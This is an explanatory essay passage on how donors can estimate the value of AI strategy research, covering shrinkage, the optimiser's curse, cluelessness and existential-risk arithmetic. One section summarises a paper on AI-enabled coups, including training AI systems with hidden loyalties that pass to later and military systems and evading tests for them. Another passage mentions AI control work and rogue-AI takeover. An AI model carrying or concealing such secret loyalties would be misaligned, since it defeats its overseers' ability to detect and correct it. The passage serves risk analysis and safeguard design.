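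For strategy research, a second estimate might start from the whole field's effect. If all work on AI governance this decade lowers existential risk by one percentage point, and GovAI deserves 5% of the credit, GovAI's share is five basis points. That is very close to the 5.2 that Sempere's ranges give when multiplied correctly. The match would be reassuring if the two inputs were chosen independently of the first estimate, but it is no evidence if the same person guessed them after seeing that answer.

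In 2022 Sempere tested how consistent each person's estimates are by asking six researchers to value nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018, most of them between $100,000 and $1.1 million. All six used an app to compare the grants in pairs and state how many times more valuable one was than the other. Five of them also used a second method, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a larger benchmark, a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

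They gave each answer as a 90% interval, and in many cases a person's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap. At least one of the two must then miss the true value, so if each method missed only 10% of the time, this could happen for at most one grant in five. Sempere was very surprised, and thought the intervals, many of which covered only a factor of ten, were generally too narrow.

A donor who uses one method once would not see how much their estimate can vary. Estimating twice, some days apart and by different methods, takes an hour or two and gives a more realistic idea of the error than the first range that came to mind.

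### A second person

About a month later, five of Sempere's six participants discussed the grants for an hour, and the sixth only read the notes. All six then estimated again, and their new ranges mostly agreed. For a grant to GovAI's work at Oxford, all six ranges included the values between 48 and 54, on a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100.

Overlap is an easy test to pass, though. One of those six ranges ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost anything. Another started at −16, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm, while a third started at 48.

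Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have learned facts from one another or deferred to whoever knew most about each grant, both of which would improve the estimates. They may also have given way to the most confident speaker. He chose them from his friends and colleagues and gave them all a briefing that included some of his own opinions, so they could easily have shared the same mistakes from the start. He suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants without seeing the first group's answers.

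Participants could also agree on the relative value of grants and still be wrong about their absolute value. One participant thought the GovAI grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the next best. That ratio could be right even if both grants did only a thousandth of the good that everyone supposed.

Averaging several people's estimates reduces error much less when they share the same mistakes. Suppose six people each make an estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates on a logarithmic scale cuts the typical error to a factor of 2.6. Now suppose that most of the error comes from assumptions they all hold. If the shared part of the error is 0.8 powers of ten and the individual part is 0.6, the average is still typically wrong by a factor of about seven. The six estimates differ from one another only by a factor of about four, so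 they look more reliable than they are.

The most useful second person is therefore someone outside the group. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, rebuilt a later GiveWell estimate for deworming. GiveWell had assumed that the treatment raises incomes for 40 years without any decline. According to the institute's *Deworming and decay*, this conflicts with the data in the main study GiveWell relied on, which checking the multiplication would not have revealed.

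A donor without such a colleague can ask an AI model. GiveWell tried this on six areas of its research, and its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports several useful criticisms, including that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that researchers attribute to bednets. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* puts the useful share at roughly 15% to 30% and notes that the models' numbers were unreliable. GiveWell told its author, Todd, that it had since built a better system from several AI agents. Today's models are also much stronger than those of 2025. But they were trained on the same papers and forum posts that everyone else in the field has read, so their agreement may be less independent than it looks.

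### The optimiser's curse

Even if all these checks succeed and every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, a donor who compares several groups and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, achieve less than that estimate predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*.

In the simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest introduces a bias, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is upward.

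The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values are one unit apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is still 0.54 too high on average. The original paper gave this excess as 0.22. Tim Nieman, a reader at a consulting firm, noticed that something was wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction.

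In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that a decision can be good despite the curse. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the top one is still the best bet, but the donor should expect less from it than estimated. This lower expectation matters to someone deciding whether to give, or how much.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* shows this by simulating 30 charities whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Fifteen have good evidence, with errors of about 50 lives, and 15 are speculative, with errors of about 200. The speculative charities are no better on average, but one of them has the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and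 funded the one with the highest estimate among the rest would save nearly twice as many lives.

A donor who ranks strategy research against bednets is in a similar position. If a research group comes out far ahead, some of its lead is probably due to the size of the error in its estimate. But the simulation assumes that the two kinds of charity vary equally in their true effects. If the best strategy research exceeds the typical research project by much more than the best health charity exceeds the typical health charity, a high estimate for research is more credible. The size of the correction should therefore depend on how large the spread of the errors is relative to the spread of the true values.

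### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

A prior is what somebody would believe about a grant before seeing the estimate. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should move any rough estimate towards their prior, a correction called shrinkage, and should move rougher estimates further.

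He took an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because the site has much better evidence that it is good.

Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for estimates with a known error. Cost-effectiveness varies by large factors, so it is easiest to work in powers of ten, where 1× is 0, 10× is 1 and 100× is 2. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve on this scale, then:

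corrected value = m + w × (e − m)

w = s² ÷ (s² + t²)

Here m is the centre of the prior, s is the prior's standard deviation, e is the estimate, and t is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The weight w is the fraction of the distance from m to e that the donor should move.

Suppose a donor thinks the typical grant is worth 1×, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale, so about two-thirds of grants lie between 0.3× and 3×. An estimate for a research group comes out at 100×, which is 2 on that scale. If the estimate's error is 1, so that it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, then w is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. The corrected value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or about 2.5×. With an error of 2, w falls to 0.06 and the result to about 1.3×, slightly better than a typical grant.

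An error of 1 is not pessimistic. The range for the GovAI estimate, from 0.06 to 21 basis points, implies an error of about 0.8 before allowing for missing routes or a badly chosen set of steps. The mistakes about worms produced an error of almost exactly 2, even though medical researchers had studied the subject for decades.

These results are medians. A donor calculating expected value needs the means, which are 4.3× for an error of 1 and 2.4× for an error of 2. Under this prior, a grant with no estimate already has a mean of 1.9×, so the first estimate slightly more than doubles the grant's expected value and the second raises it by about a quarter.

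Shrinkage also shows how much the earlier checks help. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* points out that a second, independent estimate reduces the error even if it is just as rough. If the second estimate is also 100×, the combined error falls from 1 to 0.7 and the corrected median rises from 2.5× to 4.6×. If the second person copied the first one's assumptions, the corrected median stays at 2.5×.

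Karnofsky was mainly worried about extravagant claims. Donors often try to be cautious by dividing an estimate by ten, or by assuming a 99% chance that it is worthless, and find that the result is still enormous. He argued that for very rough estimates the error grows with the claim. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X has an error of X, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and a claim of 10 to about 0.1, so above 1, a larger claim gives a smaller corrected value. Toby Ord agreed that the error should grow with the claim but doubted that it should grow as fast.

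### The prior is a guess too

The formula needs a prior, and nobody has measured one for strategy research. Widening the prior in the example greatly changes the answer.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Share of grants at 100× or better | Corrected median, error of 1 | Corrected median, error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| 1 | 1 in 44 | 10× | 2.5× |
| 1.5 | 1 in 11 | 24× | 5.2× |

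The result also depends on the centre of the prior. If the typical grant in the comparison is worth 10× instead of 1×, perhaps because a specialist funder has already screened the grants, the first result rises from 2.5× to 16×. Karnofsky admitted that he did not know which group to use. For a deworming charity, the prior could be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody had a figure for any of them.

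David Barry, a reader of his post, thought this explained a dispute between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which was then recommending charities based on published estimates that GiveWell distrusted. Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, or about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. He believed GiveWell assumed something like the wider spread and Giving What We Can something like the narrower one.

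Shulman objected that Karnofsky's bell curves implied that outstanding charities were practically impossible. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical health spending in rich ones, and the campaign against smallpox did better still. Someone whose prior ruled out such results would have to dismiss the evidence for them as a mistake or a hoax. Karnofsky replied that a bell curve in powers of ten, as in the example above, was quite defensible. Ord thought that even this curve gave too low a probability to the very best projects, and none to projects that do harm.

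The narrowest prior in the table is open to Shulman's objection. It implies that only one grant in 32,000 is a hundred times as good as a typical one, which is hard to believe about charity as a whole. It is easier to believe about the few dozen AI groups a specialist funder might consider, because the worst proposals never get that far.

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), a former GiveWell analyst rejects the whole procedure. A proper correction needs records of past estimates and of how the same projects turned out, which nobody has for new causes. People then use a hunch instead and call the result Bayesian, after the theorem behind the formula. The analyst would rather assess a grant with several unrelated models and favour work with observable results.

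The people behind the formula partly agreed. Amodei thought the formula could show that a raw estimate was misleading, but was much harder to use for a precise calculation. Karnofsky preferred to state his intuition openly and let others argue with it.

That is a good reason not to quote 2.5× as a finding, but the table still shows what a donor must believe. A donor who treats the research group as 24 times as good as a typical grant has to think that about one grant in 11 reaches 100×, and that the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Two donors who disagree about the group can use the table to find out which of these beliefs they disagree on.

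### Correcting only once

GiveWell now adjusts the inputs it doubts instead of the final figure. One well-known trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. Nobody has replicated the result, and it seems too large given the small effects on schooling, so GiveWell multiplies it by 0.13 and uses 1.3%. Its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a whole programme's cost-effectiveness is.

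Noah Haber, who won a prize from GiveWell for criticising its methods, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell answered that this would penalise programmes twice for the same doubts, since it had already lowered the doubtful inputs. It acknowledged that it could not tell whether 0.13 was right, because nobody observes the true effect. *The best cause will disappoint you* also expresses some doubt, because judging each programme separately probably still favours those with noisier evidence.

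In strategy research, the estimated change in somebody's decision usually needs this treatment most. For the invented law, that is the two-point rise in the chance of passage, an estimate that probably came from the group asking for the money. A sceptical donor could cut the rise to one point and accept the resulting $10 million per basis point, or keep the two points and shrink the final result. Doing both would count the same doubt twice and make the group look worse than the donor believes it is.

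## When even the direction of the effect is uncertain

Shrinkage can lower the estimate for a research group from 100× to 2.5×, but not below zero, because the formula works in powers of ten, which are always positive. The formula suits work whose worst outcome is to achieve nothing. Research on AI strategy might also do harm, so a donor has to ask whether its effect is good or bad before asking how large it is.

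### A paper on how to seize power

Forethought's paper on coups describes how a head of state or the leader of an AI company could use AI to take control of a country. One method is to train AI systems to be secretly loyal to a single person. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to later systems, including military ones.

Companies and governments can use such a description to design safeguards. Tom Davidson, one of the paper's authors, gives an example in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Each company could deposit copies of its models in a secure place, where inspectors could test them years later with better methods. Anyone who had planted a secret loyalty in a model could not then destroy the evidence.

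A would-be dictator can learn from the same research that defenders need. For example, Davidson wants people to study how hard it would be to train a secret loyalty without detection, and how much better an insider could hide one after learning about the company's defences.

Other readers might do harm without planning a coup. A politician who fears that a rival will seize power with AI might try to put allies in charge of it first. In many settings Davidson prefers to talk about "system integrity" or checks and balances, because "coup" sounds extreme and can seem like an accusation against particular people. Milder language may reassure the politician, but it doesn't make the research any less useful to the insider.

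Suppose that publishing such a paper has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. Its expected value is:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−1) = +0.2

If the chance of doing good is 50% instead, the expected value is zero, and at 40% it is −0.2. If the worst outcome were no effect, the same ten-point error would only reduce the expected value from 0.6 to 0.5.

A small chance of harm can cancel out a much larger chance of benefit if the harm is large enough. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of prompting safeguards that lower existential risk by one basis point, and a 2% chance of teaching a malicious reader enough to raise it by five. The expected net reduction in risk is 0.2 minus 0.1, or 0.1 basis points. If the chance of harm is 4% instead, the expected net reduction is zero.

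There are still reasons to expect more good than harm. Someone who runs a government or an AI company and wants more power has a strong motive to work out a plan without published research, and plenty of advisers to help. The legislators who would have to stop that person have many other worries, so they would probably learn more from a public warning. This is a good argument for publishing the general warning, but a much weaker one for publishing a detailed study of which secret loyalties escape which tests.

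Safeguards that succeed in preventing a human coup could still have a bad effect overall. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems will seize power and destroy nearly all the value of the future, and that a human coup would remove this danger by ending the race between AI developers. If the resulting dictatorship would destroy 10% of the future's value, preventing the coup raises the expected loss from 10% to about 20%. If the dictatorship would destroy 70%, preventing the coup lowers the expected loss from 70% to about 20%.

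The assumption that a coup would make AI safer is doubtful. Somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust it with much of that power, and tests for deliberately planted loyalties might also catch dangerous goals that an AI system acquired by accident. But a donor can't settle the question by counting the officials who read the paper.

### Greaves on cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no sound basis for judging whether an act's total effects are good or bad. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless version of the problem from a more serious one.

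The first premise of the harmless version is that an act's consequences include everything it leads to, however distant. The second is that most of these consequences are unforeseeable and don't fade with time. For example, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children then affect the world for centuries.

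The third premise is that these effects don't cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go left or right. After 100 steps, the walker is on average about 8 steps from the start, and after 10,000 steps about 80. The total effect of an act's unforeseen consequences tends to grow in the same way, and soon exceeds the benefit to the old lady. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than walking past.

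Greaves thinks people can accept that conclusion, because they choose by expected value, before they can know how history will turn out. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might lead to one in the same way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of not helping.

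This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied everywhere. A book of unknown colour would have a one-in-two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if the options are ten colours. Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but she thinks it clearly works in the old lady example.

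The serious version, which she calls complex cluelessness, has three conditions:

- There are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than the other's.
- There are other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

The coups paper appears to meet all three conditions. An insider could learn from it how to hide a secret loyalty, and there is no matching risk that someone would learn this because the paper wasn't published. A legislator could also act on the paper, but that is a different kind of effect with a different probability, and there is no reason to expect the two to balance exactly.

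Greaves's example is bednets. Saving a child's life also changes the size of the population, both directly and through parents' later decisions about having children. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and these effects may outweigh the benefit to the child. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. A donor who gives up on AI strategy and buys nets therefore has a much better estimate of deaths prevented, but still faces cluelessness about the total effect.

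A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between the two versions fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, it is uncertain whether even helping the old lady does more good than harm overall.

### A range of probabilities

Some philosophers think that when the evidence doesn't favour one probability over another, a person should hold a set of them, called imprecise probabilities. Suppose a donor considers every value from 45% to 65% equally defensible for the chance that the coups paper does one unit of good rather than one unit of harm. The expected value then ranges from −0.1 at 45% to +0.3 at 65%, so the donor has no single expected value.

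The donor has no weights for the values between 45% and 65%, so this range has no mean, unlike the ranges in Sempere's estimate for GovAI. Using the midpoint, 55%, would give +0.1, but would require a judgement that the donor said the evidence doesn't support.

Greaves considers three rules for acting on such a range. Here they are applied to a choice between publishing the paper and doing nothing, which has a value of zero:

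| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An act is allowed unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range | Both are allowed |
| An act is allowed only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range | Neither is allowed |
| An act is clearly allowed or clearly forbidden only if every probability agrees | Neither has a definite status |

She tentatively prefers the third, because it best explains why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. The first treats publishing and not publishing as identical options, and people don't agonise over choosing between identical options.

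A range of probabilities can still be enough to make some decisions. If another project is certain to do 0.4 units of good for the same money, it beats the paper at every probability from 45% to 65%, so all three rules favour it.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves's donor can at least list the reasons on each side. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on what he calls unawareness, adds that there are many important consequences that no one has thought of, and others that people understand only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a future in which humans get nothing and one in which they keep 1% of the reachable universe.

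In *Cluelessness*, a summary of the series, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out three premises. First, to be justified in preferring one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, now and in the future, a person needs reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that act the higher expected value. Second, someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no reason to expect this, or to expect that the two acts would come out equal. Third, everyone's understanding is that coarse for any two acts. Together, these premises imply that concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to prefer any act to any other.

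The third premise needs the most support. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, illustrates it with work on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. In one version, the work makes a future run by rogue AI two percentage points less likely. A future run by benevolent humans becomes one point more likely, one run by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and all other outcomes together 0.9 points more likely. If these futures are worth 0.7, B, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the effect of the work is:

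−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × B + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.010 × B − 0.0142

The effect is +0.0058 when B is 2 and −0.0122 when B is 0.2. The sign changes when B is 1.42, so in this version the work does good only if a future run by benevolent humans is at least twice as good as one run by rogue AI.

DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, and that this is the point, since nobody has better ones. But a B of 0.2 means that benevolent humans would produce a future less than a third as good as rogue AI would. He defends including it by arguing that nobody knows how the two would compare in their willingness to cooperate or reconsider their values. Many readers will still find it too unlikely to deserve as much weight as a B of 2.

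Greaves and MacAskill, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, say that the range is much narrower than this. They think that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves only one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire, for instance by making AI companies complacent. Neither side has a test that would settle which probabilities are reasonable.

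### Having to choose anyway

One reply is that people need precise probabilities to act. A donor with $1 million must either give it to Forethought or not, and either choice is a bet. Greaves allows that this may be right, in which case a rational person settles on a probability and calculates the expected value.

Precise probabilities do prevent some mistakes. Suppose one grant gains three units if governments respond well to warnings about AI and loses two if they respond badly, while a second grant does the reverse. Together, the two grants gain one unit however governments respond. For a donor whose probability of a good response ranges from 30% to 70%, each grant has an expected value between −0.5 and +1.5 units. Under the most permissive of Greaves's rules, that donor could reject the first grant today and the second tomorrow, and so miss a certain gain. A donor with any single probability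 would accept at least one of them.

DiGiovanni answers a related argument by denying that people must judge each decision separately from earlier ones. A donor could notice that the two grants belong together and make both, but a donor with hundreds of grants to consider won't always notice such connections. Using precise probabilities therefore helps keep many decisions consistent, but it doesn't supply evidence. After reading the same arguments, a donor who settles on 55% for the coups paper will support it, while another who settles on 49% will oppose it.

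Others reply that unforeseen effects cancel out. Greaves argues that they do in the case of the old lady, because the stories come in matching pairs. DiGiovanni doubts that this holds for everything people haven't thought of, because each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. Someone who learns of one unexpected way a project could backfire should probably suspect there are others. Robi Rahman, a reader, replied that people could then correct their estimates in the direction of the discoveries and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and nobody knows how to combine them.

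Rahman's suggestion is more practical than that answer suggests. If a research group found that four of its last five surprises were unpleasant, it could reasonably become more pessimistic about the next project. It would have to guess the size of the change, but it would have a reason for the direction.

A third reply, which is true, is that donors and researchers still have to choose even if they decline to estimate. A donor may refuse to fund the coups paper because its effects are unclear, but the effects of not having the paper are equally unclear. DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose, but says this gives them no reason to choose one way or the other. He thinks they can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

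Taken literally, DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to almost everything people do for the general good, which is a reason to suspect one of his premises. Greaves points out that going to war, raising taxes and having children all meet her three conditions, yet most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. DiGiovanni answers that everyday goals are much narrower than the good of everyone for all time, and that people have learned from experience how to pursue them. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a response to his argument, objects that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends starting with the reasons for and against an act instead of trying to assess total welfare.

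Beginning with reasons would mean asking whether legislators learn more from the coups paper than insiders do, which people can investigate. DiGiovanni would still want to know why the answer should guide us about effects over millions of years, and nobody has a convincing explanation. But somebody who wants to protect people alive today from a dictatorship doesn't need that explanation.

### How much future a basis point saves

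Even if a project is certain to lower existential risk, the benefit may be far smaller than its supporters claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this confuses the risk in one period with the risk over all time. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even a millionth of a percentage point, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this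 century, roughly 100,000 times higher.

A grant made today can mostly affect the risk in this century. If every later century carries the same risk r, surviving this one gives humanity 1 ÷ r centuries on average, counting this one. With a billion lives per century, one basis point is then worth:

0.0001 × 1 billion ÷ r

| Risk in each century | Average centuries gained by surviving this one | Lives saved by one basis point this century |
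|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 million |
| None after this century | 10 million | 1 trillion |

The figure in the last row is two million times the figure in the first. The table also shows that if existential risk stays high, each reduction in it saves fewer lives, which is contrary to the common argument that high risk makes reducing it important.

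Thorstad's second objection is that estimates for one danger often leave out all the others. In one model, a $250 billion programme reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. If that risk is 2% per century, the programme costs about 13 cents per year of life saved. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's correction raises that cost to $50. If the programme affects only this century, the cost is $250 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

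His third objection is that Bostrom's calculation keeps the population at a billion, even though women in many countries now have fewer than two children on average. One projection that Thorstad cites puts the number of people yet to be born at 20 billion to 30 billion, even without a catastrophe. That estimate would be far too low if birth rates recovered or people created digital minds.

These corrections make a large difference, but they don't always reverse a decision. In the first row of the table, the cost per life saved is still only $10 at the invented AI safety law's $5 million per basis point, compared with about $5,000 for bednets. At Zhang's $300 million per basis point, it is $600. It exceeds the cost for bednets only at a price like Open Philanthropy's cautious $20 billion per basis point, which gives $40,000 per life.

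Thorstad recognises one important exception. Risk might be high now but soon fall to a very low level for good, a scenario he calls the Time of Perils. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, disagrees that correcting the mistakes makes the case for reducing existential risk much shakier. A small chance of lasting safety is enough to make the estimate enormous again. If there is a 1% chance that the last row of the table is right and a 99% chance that the first is, one basis point saves about 10 billion lives in expectation, and nearly all of them come from that 1%. A donor who thinks the chance is 0.01% gets 100 million instead. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

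Thorstad also concludes that if earlier calculations left out three considerations this important, later ones are probably leaving out others, which brings back the problem of cluelessness.

### The figure and the judgement behind it

Thorstad's objections count mainly against particular published figures, such as lives saved or dollars of benefit per basis point. They don't affect claims about the risk in this century, and they give no reason to think that lowering the risk is bad. But they weaken the judgement that work on existential risk must be far better than anything else a donor could support.

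Imprecise probabilities are a reason not to publish a single number when the evidence supports only a range. A group can still say with confidence that its work does good if the whole range is positive, but not if it runs from −0.1 to +0.3. Leaving out the figure doesn't solve this problem, because "We think this paper was worth publishing" implies that the true value is positive, just as an estimate of +0.2 does.

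If the arguments from complex cluelessness and unawareness succeed, they undermine a grantmaker's instinct, a list of influential readers and a recommendation from a respected donor as much as a numerical estimate. A research group could not consistently use them to explain why it has no impact figure while telling donors that its work is an outstanding way to improve the long-run future.

The Long-Term Future Fund is more open about this. According to a comment on *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions* (Kaleem, 2024), the fund states on its website that there is "no robust way of knowing" whether success on its proxy measures will improve the long-term future. It makes grants anyway. A donor can reasonably do the same, as long as they treat their belief that the work does good as a judgement that could be wrong, whether or not anyone has put a number on it.

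## Deciding whether an estimate is worth making

Some people think strategy research does a great deal of good but see little use in estimating how much. Forethought seems to take this view. In its appeal of 21 November 2025, its head called the organisation a good but "high variance" bet. Forethought also said there that a back-of-the-envelope estimate was difficult to make, that it was a young organisation, that its research depended on occasional large successes, and that it wanted money with few restrictions because its topics might change.

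When a reader asked what "BOTEC" meant, Forethought added that its work "doesn't lend itself easily" to quantitative estimates of expected impact. It gave no further argument, and did not say that an estimate would mislead donors or that its staff had never tried to make one. It told donors that extra money would, in expectation, lead to more good research, so it was not claiming to be clueless about the effect of donations. Forethought's donation page lists achievements and testimonials but doesn't discuss estimates.

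Changing research topics are a bigger problem for an estimate than high variance, because nobody can trace the path from a paper that hasn't been planned yet to an outcome. High variance alone doesn't prevent an estimate. A lottery ticket has very high variance, but anyone who knows the prizes and the odds can calculate its expected value.

Funders sometimes avoid this problem by looking at past results. Coefficient describes a small fundraising group that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for charities that GiveWell recommends. The funder subtracted 15% for donors who already knew about effective giving, which left $2.27 for each dollar spent, and used that figure to predict the group's results over the next two years. A similar estimate for Forethought would need a value for results such as the change in 80,000 Hours' ranking, and the evidence stops well short of showing that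 this change had any effect on the world.

Some of Forethought's plans are easier to estimate. It would spend part of any extra money on fellowships and events, and CAIS has estimated the effects of comparable programmes in research years. A donor could do the same for the fellowships and leave the research without a figure.

### A bet at 100 to 1

Other people have argued against such estimates at greater length. In a 2021 online exchange with Linch Zhang, one researcher offered to bet 100 to 1 that Zhang could not build a good quantitative model of a typical long-term question in 1,000 hours of work, implying that the researcher put the chance of success below 1%. The model would have to cover most of the relevant considerations and base its inputs on more than gut feeling.

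The researcher's example was a choice between employers, some of which would allow more freedom to choose research topics, speak in public or change career later. To value that freedom, the model would have to predict what research the person would do at each employer and convert it into the same units as donations. It would also need a value for speaking in public, which might draw people into the field or persuade a future decision-maker. The researcher expected to set most of these inputs by instinct, even after the work of building the model.

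Better evidence is expensive even where it can be collected. Hickman (2025) explains in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* that GiveWell drew on a survey of people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya to decide how to weigh the lives of children against those of adults. Nobody can commission an equivalent survey to find out whether a dictatorship equipped with AI would last.

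Zhang accepted that long-term questions are harder to model than global poverty, but argued that this was no reason to model them less, because a model should be compared with whatever people would use instead. Doctors can't test their ideas as thoroughly as physicists can, for example, but a clinical trial is still a better guide to a drug than a doctor's intuition. The researcher replied that nobody can run a trial of an arms race, and trusted models much less than other methods on most of these questions.

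Neither of them had a record of past decisions to show which method works better. The bet was also about a far more ambitious model than most donors need. Sempere's four-number estimate for GovAI would certainly fail the researcher's test, but it didn't take 1,000 hours. If it took an afternoon, it would only need to improve a decision slightly to be worth the time.

Another participant proposed a lower standard, under which a model would succeed if its inputs had reasonable ranges and it changed the minds of people who knew the field. Such a model might compare how much some kinds of safety research speed up AI with how much safer they make it. The researcher agreed that this would count as success, but thought it would be hard to achieve.

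Zhang also questioned people's habit of letting a model that contradicts their instincts shift their opinion a little, then following their opinion. They could instead use their instincts to look for faults in the model, correct it, and follow the corrected version. Zhang thought this approach had not been tried properly. It leaves a list of the changes made to the model, including those made only because the answer felt wrong, so other people can challenge them.

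### Estimates that go out of date

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public figures on how much a $10 million donation to a particular group would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient and used to work at GiveWell, was one of the people who explained why there were so few. She was giving her own views.

Zabel's first reason was that the field changes quickly. A line of technical research can come into fashion and go out again within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may become far less useful after an election. The studies GiveWell relies on take much longer. Zabel believed one took eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field had existed.

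This is a strong argument against spending a year on an estimate, but a weaker one against spending a day. Written estimates are also easy to update. Suppose an election makes the hypothetical AI safety law less likely to pass even with the grant. A donor who has written down the inputs can change that probability and recalculate the cost per basis point in a minute, while one who remembers only that the group seemed promising has to start again.

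Her second reason was that few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving in response to the figures. That was probably true in September 2025, but the number of donors may be rising quickly. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Many of them will rely on advisers, but advisers can use estimates too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, told Trazzi that it uses them. This reason also applies only to estimates made for other people, because a donor who makes one privately only needs it to influence a single decision.

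Zabel also pointed out that comparing AI charities with GiveWell's raises difficult questions, such as how many people will live in the far future and how much their lives should count. Neel Nanda suggested stating assumptions first, then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. Donors who disagree about the far future could then use different estimates, or agree to compare AI groups only with one another, which would avoid many of these questions.

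### Betting on rare successes

Forethought called its research "hits-based", a term that Coefficient popularised in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy. A hits-based funder expects a few very large successes to produce much of its impact and make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy said that year that it would support work with a high enough expected value even if the work was more than 90% likely to fail.

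Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Coefficient considers them equally good, because both prevent 500 deaths in expectation.

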